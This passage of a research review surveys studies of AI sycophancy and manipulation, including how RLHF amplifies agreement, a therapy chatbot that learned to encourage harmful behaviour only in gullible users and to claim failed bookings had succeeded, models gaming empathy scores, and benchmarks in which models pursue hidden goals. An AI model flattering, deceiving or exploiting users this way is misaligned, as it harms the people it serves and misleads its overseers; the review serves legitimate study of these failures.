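Applying the view to a chatbot requires knowing its aim, but a language model may have no aim that outlasts its instructions. Even those instructions may not determine what it does. In *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (2026), researchers gave a system a secret order to recommend one of two products, by lying and pressure if necessary, in 25 fictional scenarios. In one set-up, the model that answered the user saw the order. In the other, one component extracted the motive, another rewrote it to respect truth and the user's autonomy, and a third answered without seeing the original. The two set-ups could give opposite advice in response to the same order.

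One reply is to look for the aim in the company instead of the model. A sponsor who pays for recommendations wants the same thing however the developer designs the software. Another is to look for the aim in training. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) holds that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. A chatbot that earns reward for long conversations has an incentive to prolong them, even if no instruction mentions it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a similar definition, under which a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, even if it doesn't reason or plan as a human does.

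These replies answer the objection, but they make "hidden aim" ambiguous. A company may want satisfied customers and instruct its model to give honest advice, but still train it on a reward that favours flattery. The company may then not know what aim its product serves.

### Harm without a hidden aim

Users can also be harmed when an AI has no hidden aim. In Sabour and colleagues' study, people switched to preferring a harmful option in 28% of the financial decisions even after talking with the neutral agent. In the month-long trial of relationship-seeking models, some participants came to like the chatbot less and miss it more, although no sponsor stood to gain.

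A defender of the view can answer that encouraging dependence by accident is a different wrong from having a hidden aim, much as a careless doctor differs from one who takes bribes. This is fair, but it means the view covers only one of the two wrongs. Finding every hidden aim would not protect people from accidental dependence, so someone would still have to measure how a chatbot's warmth affects them.

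PUPPET also includes prosocial incentives. A chatbot that secretly steers someone away from overwork may be serving their interests, but it conceals its aim just as a sales agent does. *The Hidden Puppet Master* acknowledges that such steering can be good for society and still paternalistic towards the individual. Whether a chatbot serves the user is therefore a separate question from whether it is open with them. The pension example does not separate the two because the friend fails on both counts.

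### Finding an aim from the outside

An outside tester normally sees a chatbot's words, not its instructions or the company's accounts, so the tester can't tell from a single recommendation whether it was meant to benefit the user or a sponsor. Software that detects manipulative tactics only partly solves this problem. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that exposes such tactics to users, but a calm, accurate recommendation with a secret sponsor may contain none.

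Comparing many replies is more informative. The bookshop experiment assigned sponsors to books at random, so any consistent difference in how the chatbot described sponsored and unsponsored books had to come from its aim. Chatbots told to persuade wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often. When chatbots only listed the sponsored books first, the descriptions hardly differed. Sponsored choices were most closely associated with caveats about the alternatives and flat descriptions of them. A tester who read only the praise for the chosen book would miss these signs.

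Velez and colleagues make a similar argument about politics. Covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in the chatbot's replies, so independent auditors could send the same questions repeatedly and check whether the replies change. If a chatbot inserted its argument into a random 3.4% of conversations, an auditor would need about 87 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the argument at least once. An auditor who asked about jobs and incomes would probably need far fewer.

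Comparison can also miss an aim that a company pursues only with certain users, or only after weeks of conversation. An auditor needs some idea of who might benefit, since a real sponsor's products aren't a random selection and may deserve some of the praise. Chatbots told to hide their intent wrote only 29 extra words about sponsored books, so the signal weakens when the company expects an audit.

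The same method makes tone relevant again. If a companion app becomes more affectionate when a subscription is about to lapse, but not when the user is grieving, the timing suggests an aim that no single affectionate message would reveal. To notice this, the tester has to measure how much empathy the app displays and record when it changes.

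## How training can teach a model to imitate empathy for effect

If a company trains its companion app on what keeps people paying, the app can learn to become more affectionate when a subscription is about to lapse, even if nobody planned it. Most chatbots learn from a similar but milder signal, whether people liked a reply.

Training on approval could make a model warmer, make it agree with users who are wrong, or make it use warmth to steer users. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a model can be warm and truthful, or agree with everything in a flat tone.

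### From approval to reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people often compare two replies and pick one. They may not know whether every statement in a reply is true, but they can tell immediately whether it sounds understanding. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons of this kind that Anthropic had released and, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs.

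Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices, and use its scores to train the chatbot. The reward model learns only which replies people chose, so if they choose replies containing "that must be so hard" more often, it can give the phrase itself a higher score, even if people liked those replies for some other reason. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to write replies that score well.

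Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse both steps mathematically. Let x be the user's message, y a reply and r(x, y) the reward model's score for that reply. In the most common version, the reward model assumes that the probability of a person preferring y to another reply y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

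Training then looks for the reply probabilities π that maximise

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base).

The first term is the average score of the model's replies. The second is a penalty for moving away from the original model, π_base, and KL measures how far the probabilities have moved. The number β is the optimisation pressure. As it increases, the penalty matters less. The solution multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its score, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

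π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z(x).

### A caring reply that outscores a correct one

Suppose a worn-out parent writes that their daughter has flu and asks whether last year's leftover antibiotics will clear it up. One reply says that antibiotics don't work against flu, which is a virus. Another says how hard this must be, praises the parent for looking after her so well, and agrees that the antibiotics should help. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the caring reply, its score is higher than the correct reply's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

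Suppose the original model gives the caring but wrong reply 20% of the time and the plain, correct one 80% of the time. The table's second column shows how often the trained model would give the wrong reply. The other two columns cover a case with a third possible reply, both sympathetic and correct. There, the original model gives the new reply 10% of the time and the plain one 70%, and 70 out of 100 raters prefer the new reply to the plain one.

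| Optimisation pressure (β) | Caring but wrong, two possible replies | Caring but wrong, three possible replies | Caring and correct, three possible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 27% | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 36% | 27% | 32% |
| 5 | 65% | 17% | 76% |
| 10 | 94% | 2% | 98% |

With only two replies, a modest 60–40 preference turns an occasional mistake into the model's usual answer. With the third reply, a sympathetic correction, the wrong answer still becomes more common at first, but strong training nearly eliminates it because raters like the correction even more. A preference for caring replies is therefore enough to make a model warm, but whether it also makes the model untruthful depends on whether people mark a reply down for correcting them, even kindly.

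Shapira and colleagues show that under weak pressure, agreement with false beliefs increases if the original model's agreeing replies score higher on average than its correcting ones. Under strong pressure, the average doesn't reliably predict the change, because a few replies with very high scores can outweigh the rest, as the kind correction does here. The result also depends on the original model's confidence. If it gave the wrong answer only once in 1,000 times, the two-reply example at β = 5 would raise that rate to less than 1%.

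The same thing can happen without retraining if a chatbot drafts several replies and sends the one with the highest score. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method to make chatbots more persuasive, though it made the Llama models slightly less accurate. If a chatbot writes 12 drafts and each has a 20% chance of being caring but wrong, there is a 93% chance that at least one will be. Under the scoring in the two-reply example, the chatbot would then always send a wrong draft.

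Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often favour agreement, and that this bias made the trained models more sycophantic, as the theory predicts. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep training from increasing agreement.

### An openly empathetic persuader

Some researchers have rewarded displayed empathy on purpose. Samad, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Empathetic Persuasion*, trained a chatbot based on GPT-2, a small early language model, to ask people to donate to Save the Children. They learned from 1,017 conversations in which one person had tried to persuade another to give. Their reward was

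R = 0.1 × R₁ + 0.1 × R₂ + 0.55 × R₃ + 0.25 × R₄,

where R₁ concerned repetition, R₂ consistency, R₃ empathy and R₄ persuasion. Empathy therefore had more than twice the weight of persuasion. To score it, a classifier sorted the chatbot's reply into one of 23 emotions, such as "caring" or "sentimental", and compared the result with the emotion in what the human persuader had written at that point. A reply earned a positive score only if the classifier gave the matching emotion a probability above two thirds. This rewards a chatbot for showing the feeling a human persuader showed, whether or not it suits the person now reading.

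Twenty people tried the system and rated it 3.91 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.98 for an earlier system. The donation rate was 68%, up from 61%, but with so few testers that difference could easily be chance. The new system also added rewards for empathy and persuasion together, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped. Samad and colleagues gave empathy a large weight because that combination of weights had the lowest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, not because they had evidence that empathy persuades. Almost the reverse weighting, with 0.1 on empathy and 0.7 on persuasion, did nearly as well, with a perplexity of 11.26 compared with 11.25 for the weights they chose.

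In one conversation, the chatbot told a hesitant user that it would give half of its earnings, two dollars. It had no earnings, but it had learned to make this kind of claim from training conversations in which the people did have money to give. Samad and colleagues warned that others could use similar methods to manipulate people.

### Rewarding approval from vulnerable users

More worryingly, a model may learn to manipulate when its developers have asked only for satisfied users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users mostly played by another language model. In each round, they collected conversations, gave a thumbs-up to those users liked most and a thumbs-down to those they disliked most, and retrained the chatbot on those marks. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct,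 a small model that already had safety training.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging them. In another setting, a chatbot learned to claim that it had booked a trip when the booking had failed, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

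The researchers then made only a small share of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other descriptions implied independence. Even when the vulnerable users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while behaving well with almost everyone else. It could also do this when the two groups' descriptions differed in some way other than gullibility.

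Targeting earns the most reward because the chatbot can please both groups. It also makes the harm hard to detect. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data during training improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful replies, even when it made up to 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, though in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of travelling.

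These results show what training can do with bad feedback. They don't measure how often real people give such feedback, because the researchers decided in advance what each kind of user would reward. But at a company with many millions of users, training could have the same effect even if only a tiny proportion of them resembled the vulnerable group.

### The GPT-4o update

User feedback may have contributed to a similar problem in ChatGPT a few months later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

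OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably favoured agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so its account is good evidence of what happened but weaker evidence that the new signal caused it.

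The failure of OpenAI's checks is better documented. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users. People who enjoy being agreed with will give good ratings to a model that agrees too much, so their ratings can't reveal the problem.

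In its first statement, OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025). The month-long trial of relationship-seeking models found a similar gap between what people liked at first and how they felt later.

### When the model can't tell who wants validation

GPT-4o seems to have become too agreeable with users in general, whereas the therapy chatbot singled out vulnerable ones. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* that this difference may depend on how much a model knows about each user. They used RLVER, a training method in which a simulated user talks with the model and the user's emotional state at the end is the reward. In the standard version, about a quarter of these users (24.6%) are secretly looking for validation, meaning that they hope the model will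 tell them they weren't to blame.

The researchers varied that share from 0 to 50% and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each mixture. They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The researchers measured how often the model told posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault on their part.

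The original model did this for 34% of the posters at fault. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers raised that figure by 3 to 4 points. Asking the model to tell them directly if they were wrong barely protected posters. The figure rose by an average of 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who didn't.

The model had not lost its ability to tell the two groups of posters apart. If H is the share of blameless posters it cleared and F the share of those at fault, signal-detection theory, a standard way to analyse such judgements, separates two quantities:

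d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2,

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes the groups better, and a lower c means that it clears everyone more readily. More validation-seekers lowered c but did not lower d′. The trends imply that with a share of 50%, the model would clear about 79% of blameless posters and 49% of those at fault, up from 61% and 34%.

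When the researchers told the model during training what each user wanted, it tailored its judgments to each user instead. It told at least 96% of those who wanted validation that they were not at fault, whether or not they were, and became stricter with the others. This supports the earlier result about vulnerable users. It also suggests that memory could make a chatbot's general agreeableness more selective, because a chatbot that remembers its users has more information about them than one that sees a single message.

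Rewarding a model for users' good feelings does not always make it sycophantic. Without validation-seekers among the users, the Qwen model cleared posters who were at fault about as often as before, although it was still rewarded for the users' emotional state. Sycophancy can also increase without the model sounding any warmer. In the models that did become more lenient, a standard measure of emotional validation barely rose or even fell. The evidence comes mainly from one small model and one kind of simulated user, and a Llama model trained without validation-seekers did become slightly more lenient.

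### Whether warmth itself causes errors

A model could also become sycophantic because developers made it warm, even without a reward for approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

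The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase was 7.4 points on ordinary questions with no personal remark. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad and narrowed to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model. When users stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

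Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers needed to check that warmth caused the errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

The control shows that training on these conversations doesn't have to make a model less accurate. But it can't show how much of the warm models' loss came from warmth, because a cold style may itself improve accuracy. Suppose the training itself lowered accuracy by 5 points and a direct, concise style raised it by 5. The cold models would then show no loss, and most of the warm models' loss would come from the training rather than from warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. They also had to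 train the cold version of GPT-4o more gently than the warm one, which makes that comparison less exact.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing comparison. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters each on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of the data kept ChatGPT's replies as they were, one made them all warm, and one varied the tone by topic. Three of their tests also appear in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. Averaged over the three models, the shares of correct answers were:

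| Test | Before training | Unchanged replies | Warm replies | Tone varied by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |

Training on the unchanged replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones, about 6 points on average. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cause is a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions. Their conclusion is convincing for these models and this amount of data. But they used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, and heavier training makes damage unrelated to tone more likely. The rewriting may also have improved some of ChatGPT's original answers, which would hide harm caused by warmth.

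Their control provides little evidence about sycophancy. They used questions about philosophy, politics and research on language technology, many of which have no agreed answer. The three models already sided with the user about 95% of the time before the extra training, so warmth could hardly make them more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues' result that warm models are more likely to accept a user's false belief therefore still stands, although it lacks a control with unchanged replies.

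Researchers can also test the claim by instructing a model to be warm, since this doesn't retrain the model and so can't erase anything it learned. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent losses this way. Shi and colleagues gave two models the same instruction and found that the effects varied by task. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55% to 43% on the medical exam but rose from 39% to 65% on school mathematics, perhaps because the long instruction made it work more methodically. GPT-4o-mini fell from 73% to 62% on general knowledge, though the scoring required an exact match and may have penalised chatty answers. So warmth can reduce accuracy without retraining, but it doesn't always do so.

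### Matching the tone to the task

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled their tests. Every reply was warm in one version, while the other used replies that were direct for mathematics, firm when a user was mistaken, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. Training on either version did much less damage than training on the ChatGPT conversations had. This may be partly because many of the examples came from the training sets of the same tests.

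The matched tone helped most with honesty. One test pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. With warm replies throughout, the share of honest answers fell in all three models: from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. With the matched tone, the share was 42% for Llama, 51% for Qwen and 62% for DeepSeek.

These figures fit the paper's title poorly. Both versions used the same questions, so the mismatch that Shi and colleagues blame for the earlier damage can't explain why constant warmth did worse. The matched tone was better for honesty than constant warmth, but the experiment had no version with an ordinary tone, so it can't show whether warmth harmed the models or firm replies helped them. On the medical exam, though, all three models did slightly better with warm replies.

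A second set of tests added an emotional sentence before or after each question. Answers to general knowledge questions got slightly worse, but honesty under pressure improved in every model, including the warm ones. This suggests that sadness alone won't always make a warm model less truthful. It doesn't directly contradict the finding about sad users, because most of the questions didn't include a false belief for the model to accept.

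### Gaming an empathy score

If developers reward empathy directly, a model may learn to raise its score instead of helping the user. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes a model whose score from an empathy reward soon levelled off near its maximum, while its results on new conversations got worse. The model had learned to use features of style that scored well, and its replies had become logically fragile. Adding a reward term that judged the reasoning behind each reply prevented this.

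Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *EMPA*, describe the typical result as templated or exaggerated empathy. They argue that a single score conflates the strength of an emotional display with its usefulness. A very emotional reply can make someone more resistant if it misses what they need. So their test follows a simulated person through a whole conversation and measures whether each turn moves them in a helpful direction.

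Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mainly on an empathy score from another model. The trained model's empathy rating on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, but its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty under pressure from 26% to 20%. The reward included a judgement of accuracy, but nothing checked the replies against correct answers. This was a single training run, so the size of the losses is uncertain.

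The score used to judge the result can also be wrong. Shi and colleagues had people rate how empathetic different replies to the same question were, then checked how often several automatic measures ranked pairs of replies in the same order as people did. GPT-4o's rankings matched people's 78% of the time. The warmth measure Ibrahim and colleagues had used matched only 31% of the time, but it was designed to detect friendly, close language, not empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues had also checked with human raters that their models sounded warmer.

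### Whether models use warmth to steer

A model can agree too readily without steering anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to imitate a warm style, but did not reward them for changing what users believed or did. One explanation they offer for this agreement is that people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learns warmth from their text learns the softening too.

The therapy chatbot is the best evidence for something closer to strategy. Williams and colleagues tested it on two versions of the same user, one gullible and one not, and it encouraged harmful behaviour only in the gullible one. They also let a version of the model write private notes before replying. In these notes, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users for their own benefit. The notes are weaker evidence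 than the replies, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

Even here, the researchers measured whether the chatbot encouraged harm, not whether it became warmer in order to do so. Its sympathy may have won the user's approval, or it may have only accompanied advice the user already wanted to hear. To find out, researchers could rate the warmth of the replies to both copies, then remove the sympathy from the harmful replies and see whether the gullible user still approved. Without these tests, the experiment shows that a model can learn whom to exploit, but it does not show that the model has learned to use empathy to do so.

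## How researchers measure manipulation in dialogue

Williams and colleagues scored their therapy chatbot on whether it encouraged harm, not on how it influenced people. Researchers who want to measure manipulation itself can test people before and after a conversation to see what changed, which measures the chatbot's efficacy. They can also count tactics such as guilt trips and false urgency in the transcript, which measures its propensity to manipulate.

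### One conversation, two scores

Suppose a user is choosing between a steady investment fund and a risky one, and rates their preference for the risky fund at 35 out of 100. The chatbot has a secret instruction to promote the risky fund. It first writes that decisions about money can be stressful. It then says, correctly, that the risky fund has grown faster over the past ten years. Finally, it warns that people who hesitate now will still be working when their friends have retired. The user then rates their preference for the risky fund again, this time at 60.

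An outcome measure records a shift of 25 points and, because the rating crossed the midpoint, a change of mind. But the user might have changed their rating anyway after thinking for ten minutes, so the researcher needs a comparison group. If people who talk to the chatbot move by 25 points on average, and similar people who only read about the funds move by 10, the conversation added 15. That figure combines the effects of the sympathetic remark, the fact and the warning, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

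A judge reading the transcript would probably label the warning an appeal to fear, so one reply in three would contain a tactic. With a broader list of tactics, the judge might also label the remark about stress a way of winning trust, which would double the score. The score would be the same if the user had laughed at the warning and chosen the steady fund. Neither measure would show that the chatbot left out the year the risky fund lost half its value, unless the judge already knew about it.

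### Google DeepMind's study

Akbulut and colleagues used both kinds of measure in the study that Google DeepMind published in March 2026. Each of the 10,101 participants (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India) considered a question about public policy, finance or health. Some rated their support for a policy. Others divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a riskier one, or chose between two invented food supplements, one of which worked better but had a higher risk of side effects.

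About a third of the participants talked with the version of Gemini 3 Pro that had instructions to manipulate, a third with the version that had only a covert goal, and the rest read information cards. The researchers told the second version not to deceive anyone or make things up. The cards also favoured one side, so the study compares one-sided conversation with one-sided reading, not with receiving no information.

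The researchers recorded two kinds of change in belief. They checked whether participants who started out opposed to the position that the model or cards promoted crossed the midpoint of the scale, which they call a flip. They also checked whether belief grew stronger in participants who started in the middle or already leaned towards that position.

They also gave each participant two chances to act, one free and one that cost money. In the policy studies, people could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus, which was $3 in the United States. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser or stake a smaller bonus on the investments they had chosen. In health, they could ask to see an adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements didn't exist, but participants had no reason to suspect this when they chose.

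| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief grew stronger | Both versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the version told to manipulate did best | The version without that instruction did worse than the cards |
| Belief flipped | Both versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Only the version told to manipulate beat the cards |
| Free action | Both versions beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
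| Action that cost money | No clear difference | Both beat the cards | No clear difference |

The weak results in health may be due as much to the comparison as to the model. The health cards were written as focus group reviews and were unusually persuasive, which left the model less to add. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other subjects. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

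To measure propensity, the researchers used an AI judge, a language model instructed to label text, to check every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making users doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal.

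In the policy studies, the share of replies with a manipulative tactic more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but none of the four outcomes differed clearly between the two versions of the model. In both finance and health, the instruction strengthened the effect on one belief outcome, but the researchers didn't count tactics in those conversations.

Individual tactics had mixed results. People were less likely to change their beliefs if the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them if it maligned other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. No tactic had a clear link with behaviour. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

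In Google DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company has released the materials, so others can repeat the study with different models. They could also extend it to companionship, romance and mental health, which Akbulut and colleagues did not test and where a caring manner probably matters most.

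### Benchmarks that label tactics

Studies of this size are expensive, and researchers cannot ethically try to talk people into something seriously harmful. Most benchmarks therefore replace the person with a simulated user and score what the chatbot writes.

In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had three models write whole conversations about purchases, personal decisions, referendums and controversial opinions, but still relied on people to label them. Seven annotators rated whether the chatbot was manipulative and whether it used each of seven tactics, including guilt-tripping, peer pressure and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement). They found manipulation in 84% of conversations when the chatbot was told to manipulate, 10% when it was told to be helpful and, more surprisingly, 75% when it was told only to be persuasive. However, the same model wrote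 both sides of each conversation, so it could write whatever user lines made a tactic fit.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model for most of the labelling. Its benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, ranging from emotional support to shopping. GPT-4o plays the user for four rounds and acts as the judge, scoring the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics. The assistant receives a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses. Before each reply, it must write down its strategy, which the judge reads but the user doesn't see.

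Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150, significantly more than the other nine models. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, so a more capable model isn't always more manipulative. Every assistant was given a target and invited to plan how to reach it, so these scores don't measure how often the models would manipulate people in ordinary use.

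The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval measures only whether a model will try to persuade someone when instructed to. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) counts a message as an attempt if it appears intended to change or strengthen what someone believes, feels or plans to do, whether or not it succeeds. The researchers wrote 600 claims, from harmless opinions to extreme and dangerous ones, and simulated users who initially disagreed with them. An AI evaluator decides whether the model made an attempt. Many models argued for harmful acts that they would have refused to help with directly. An update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost never tried to persuade users on the most harmful topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro usually did.

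Attempts are also easier to measure precisely than effects. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model was more prone to manipulate than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more effective at it. Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimated odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5. The study had too few participants to tell whether that increase was real, so the lack of evidence wasn't very reassuring.

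In *DarkBench+*, Liu, Jing and colleagues tested nearly 40 models for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that mislead users. They put 2,088 test questions to the models and had three models, two of which were also being tested, vote on how to label each reply. Two of their ten categories concern the chatbot's bond with the user. "User retention" appeared in 72% of Chinese replies and 75% of English replies to the questions meant to provoke it, while "anthropomorphization" appeared in only 4% and 2%. A researcher could therefore call the same models very prone to relationship-seeking or hardly prone to it, depending on which category they measured.

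### When nearly every reply counts as persuasion

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, April 2026) audited whether models use persuasive techniques when nobody has told them to persuade or given them a hidden target. Five models discussed 40 questions with simulated users. The questions came from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques and found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. Among 372 popular human comments on the same questions, the share was 63.4%.

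The list of techniques explains much of this result. Logical appeal, the most common technique, appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies, and it is hard to answer a question well without one. In the conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that a reply can contain a technique without being persuasive.

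A measure that flags almost every reply can't separate good advice from pressure, but it can show how a model's style changes. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the share of replies that invited the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 3.7%. This drop is more informative than the total, because a speaker who wants a particular result has little reason to encourage second thoughts.

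### Informed discussion as a standard

None of these measures shows whether a change of mind was a good one. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) approaches this question by comparing chatbots with deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then give their opinions again. People who disagree about tax policy may still accept this as a fair way to change someone's mind.

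Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four earlier polls and had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models. Most discussed a set of proposals, and a control group talked about travel. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls, both for political questions (p = .02) and for questions about AI (p = .01). The control group showed no such pattern.

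The polls had also brought people's opinions closer together, reducing the standard deviation by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. After the conversations with chatbots, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1, which wasn't clearly different from the change in the control group (p = .07).

Hewitt and colleagues caution that a chatbot may move opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll by quite different means. Their comparison also relies on averages, and a chatbot that pushed half its users too far one way and half too far the other could still produce the same average as a poll.

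### Following a belief turn by turn

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation can't show when a belief changed. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a method in which people rate their belief again after every message. In the investment example, this would show whether the user's rating rose after the sympathetic remark, the fact or the warning.

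The participants, who debated with GPT-5, fell into two groups that an overall average would describe poorly. The 44 people in one group moved by an average of about 4 points out of 100. The 40 in the other moved by about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back.

Another model rated GPT-5's messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. Across 32 conversations, appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion (p = .048), while appeals to emotion had no clear association with it. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. Asking people for a number after every message may also affect their answers, since someone who has just typed 40 may not want to type 70 a minute later.

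### Disagreement among judges

Judges agree more about whether a chatbot was manipulative than about which tactic it used, a pattern also found among the PUPPET annotators. Three annotators each read 100 of Contro and colleagues' conversations. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61 for manipulation in general, but 0.38 for gaslighting, 0.23 for guilt-tripping and 0.17 for negging (undermining someone's confidence with backhanded compliments).

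Alpha can understate agreement when most of the conversations are manipulative, because it then treats much of the agreement as chance. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this problem, was 0.80 for manipulation in general but only 0.24 for gaslighting, the lowest of any tactic. When the instruction was only to be persuasive, annotators reported gaslighting in 56% of conversations, more often than any other tactic, but their low agreement means that this figure needs particular caution.

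AI judges add another source of error. Yue and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with those of 14 people on 1,680 conversations. Some people gave much higher scores than others, so the researchers put everyone's scores on a common scale before comparing them. The correlation between the AI's scores and the people's was 0.459, which means the two sets share only about a fifth of their variation, though Yue and colleagues call it strong evidence that the AI judge is reliable.

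One result with DeepSeek-V3.2 suggests that the judge may also misclassify neutrality as manipulation. When the researchers told the model to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and for encouraging dependence fell, but its scores for "tactical deception" and "strategic sandbagging" rose. In this benchmark, sandbagging means hiding an aim behind a neutral manner, so a judge looking for hidden aims could flag any balanced answer. Yue and colleagues suggest that the increases reflect cautious wording more than harm.

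### Simulated users

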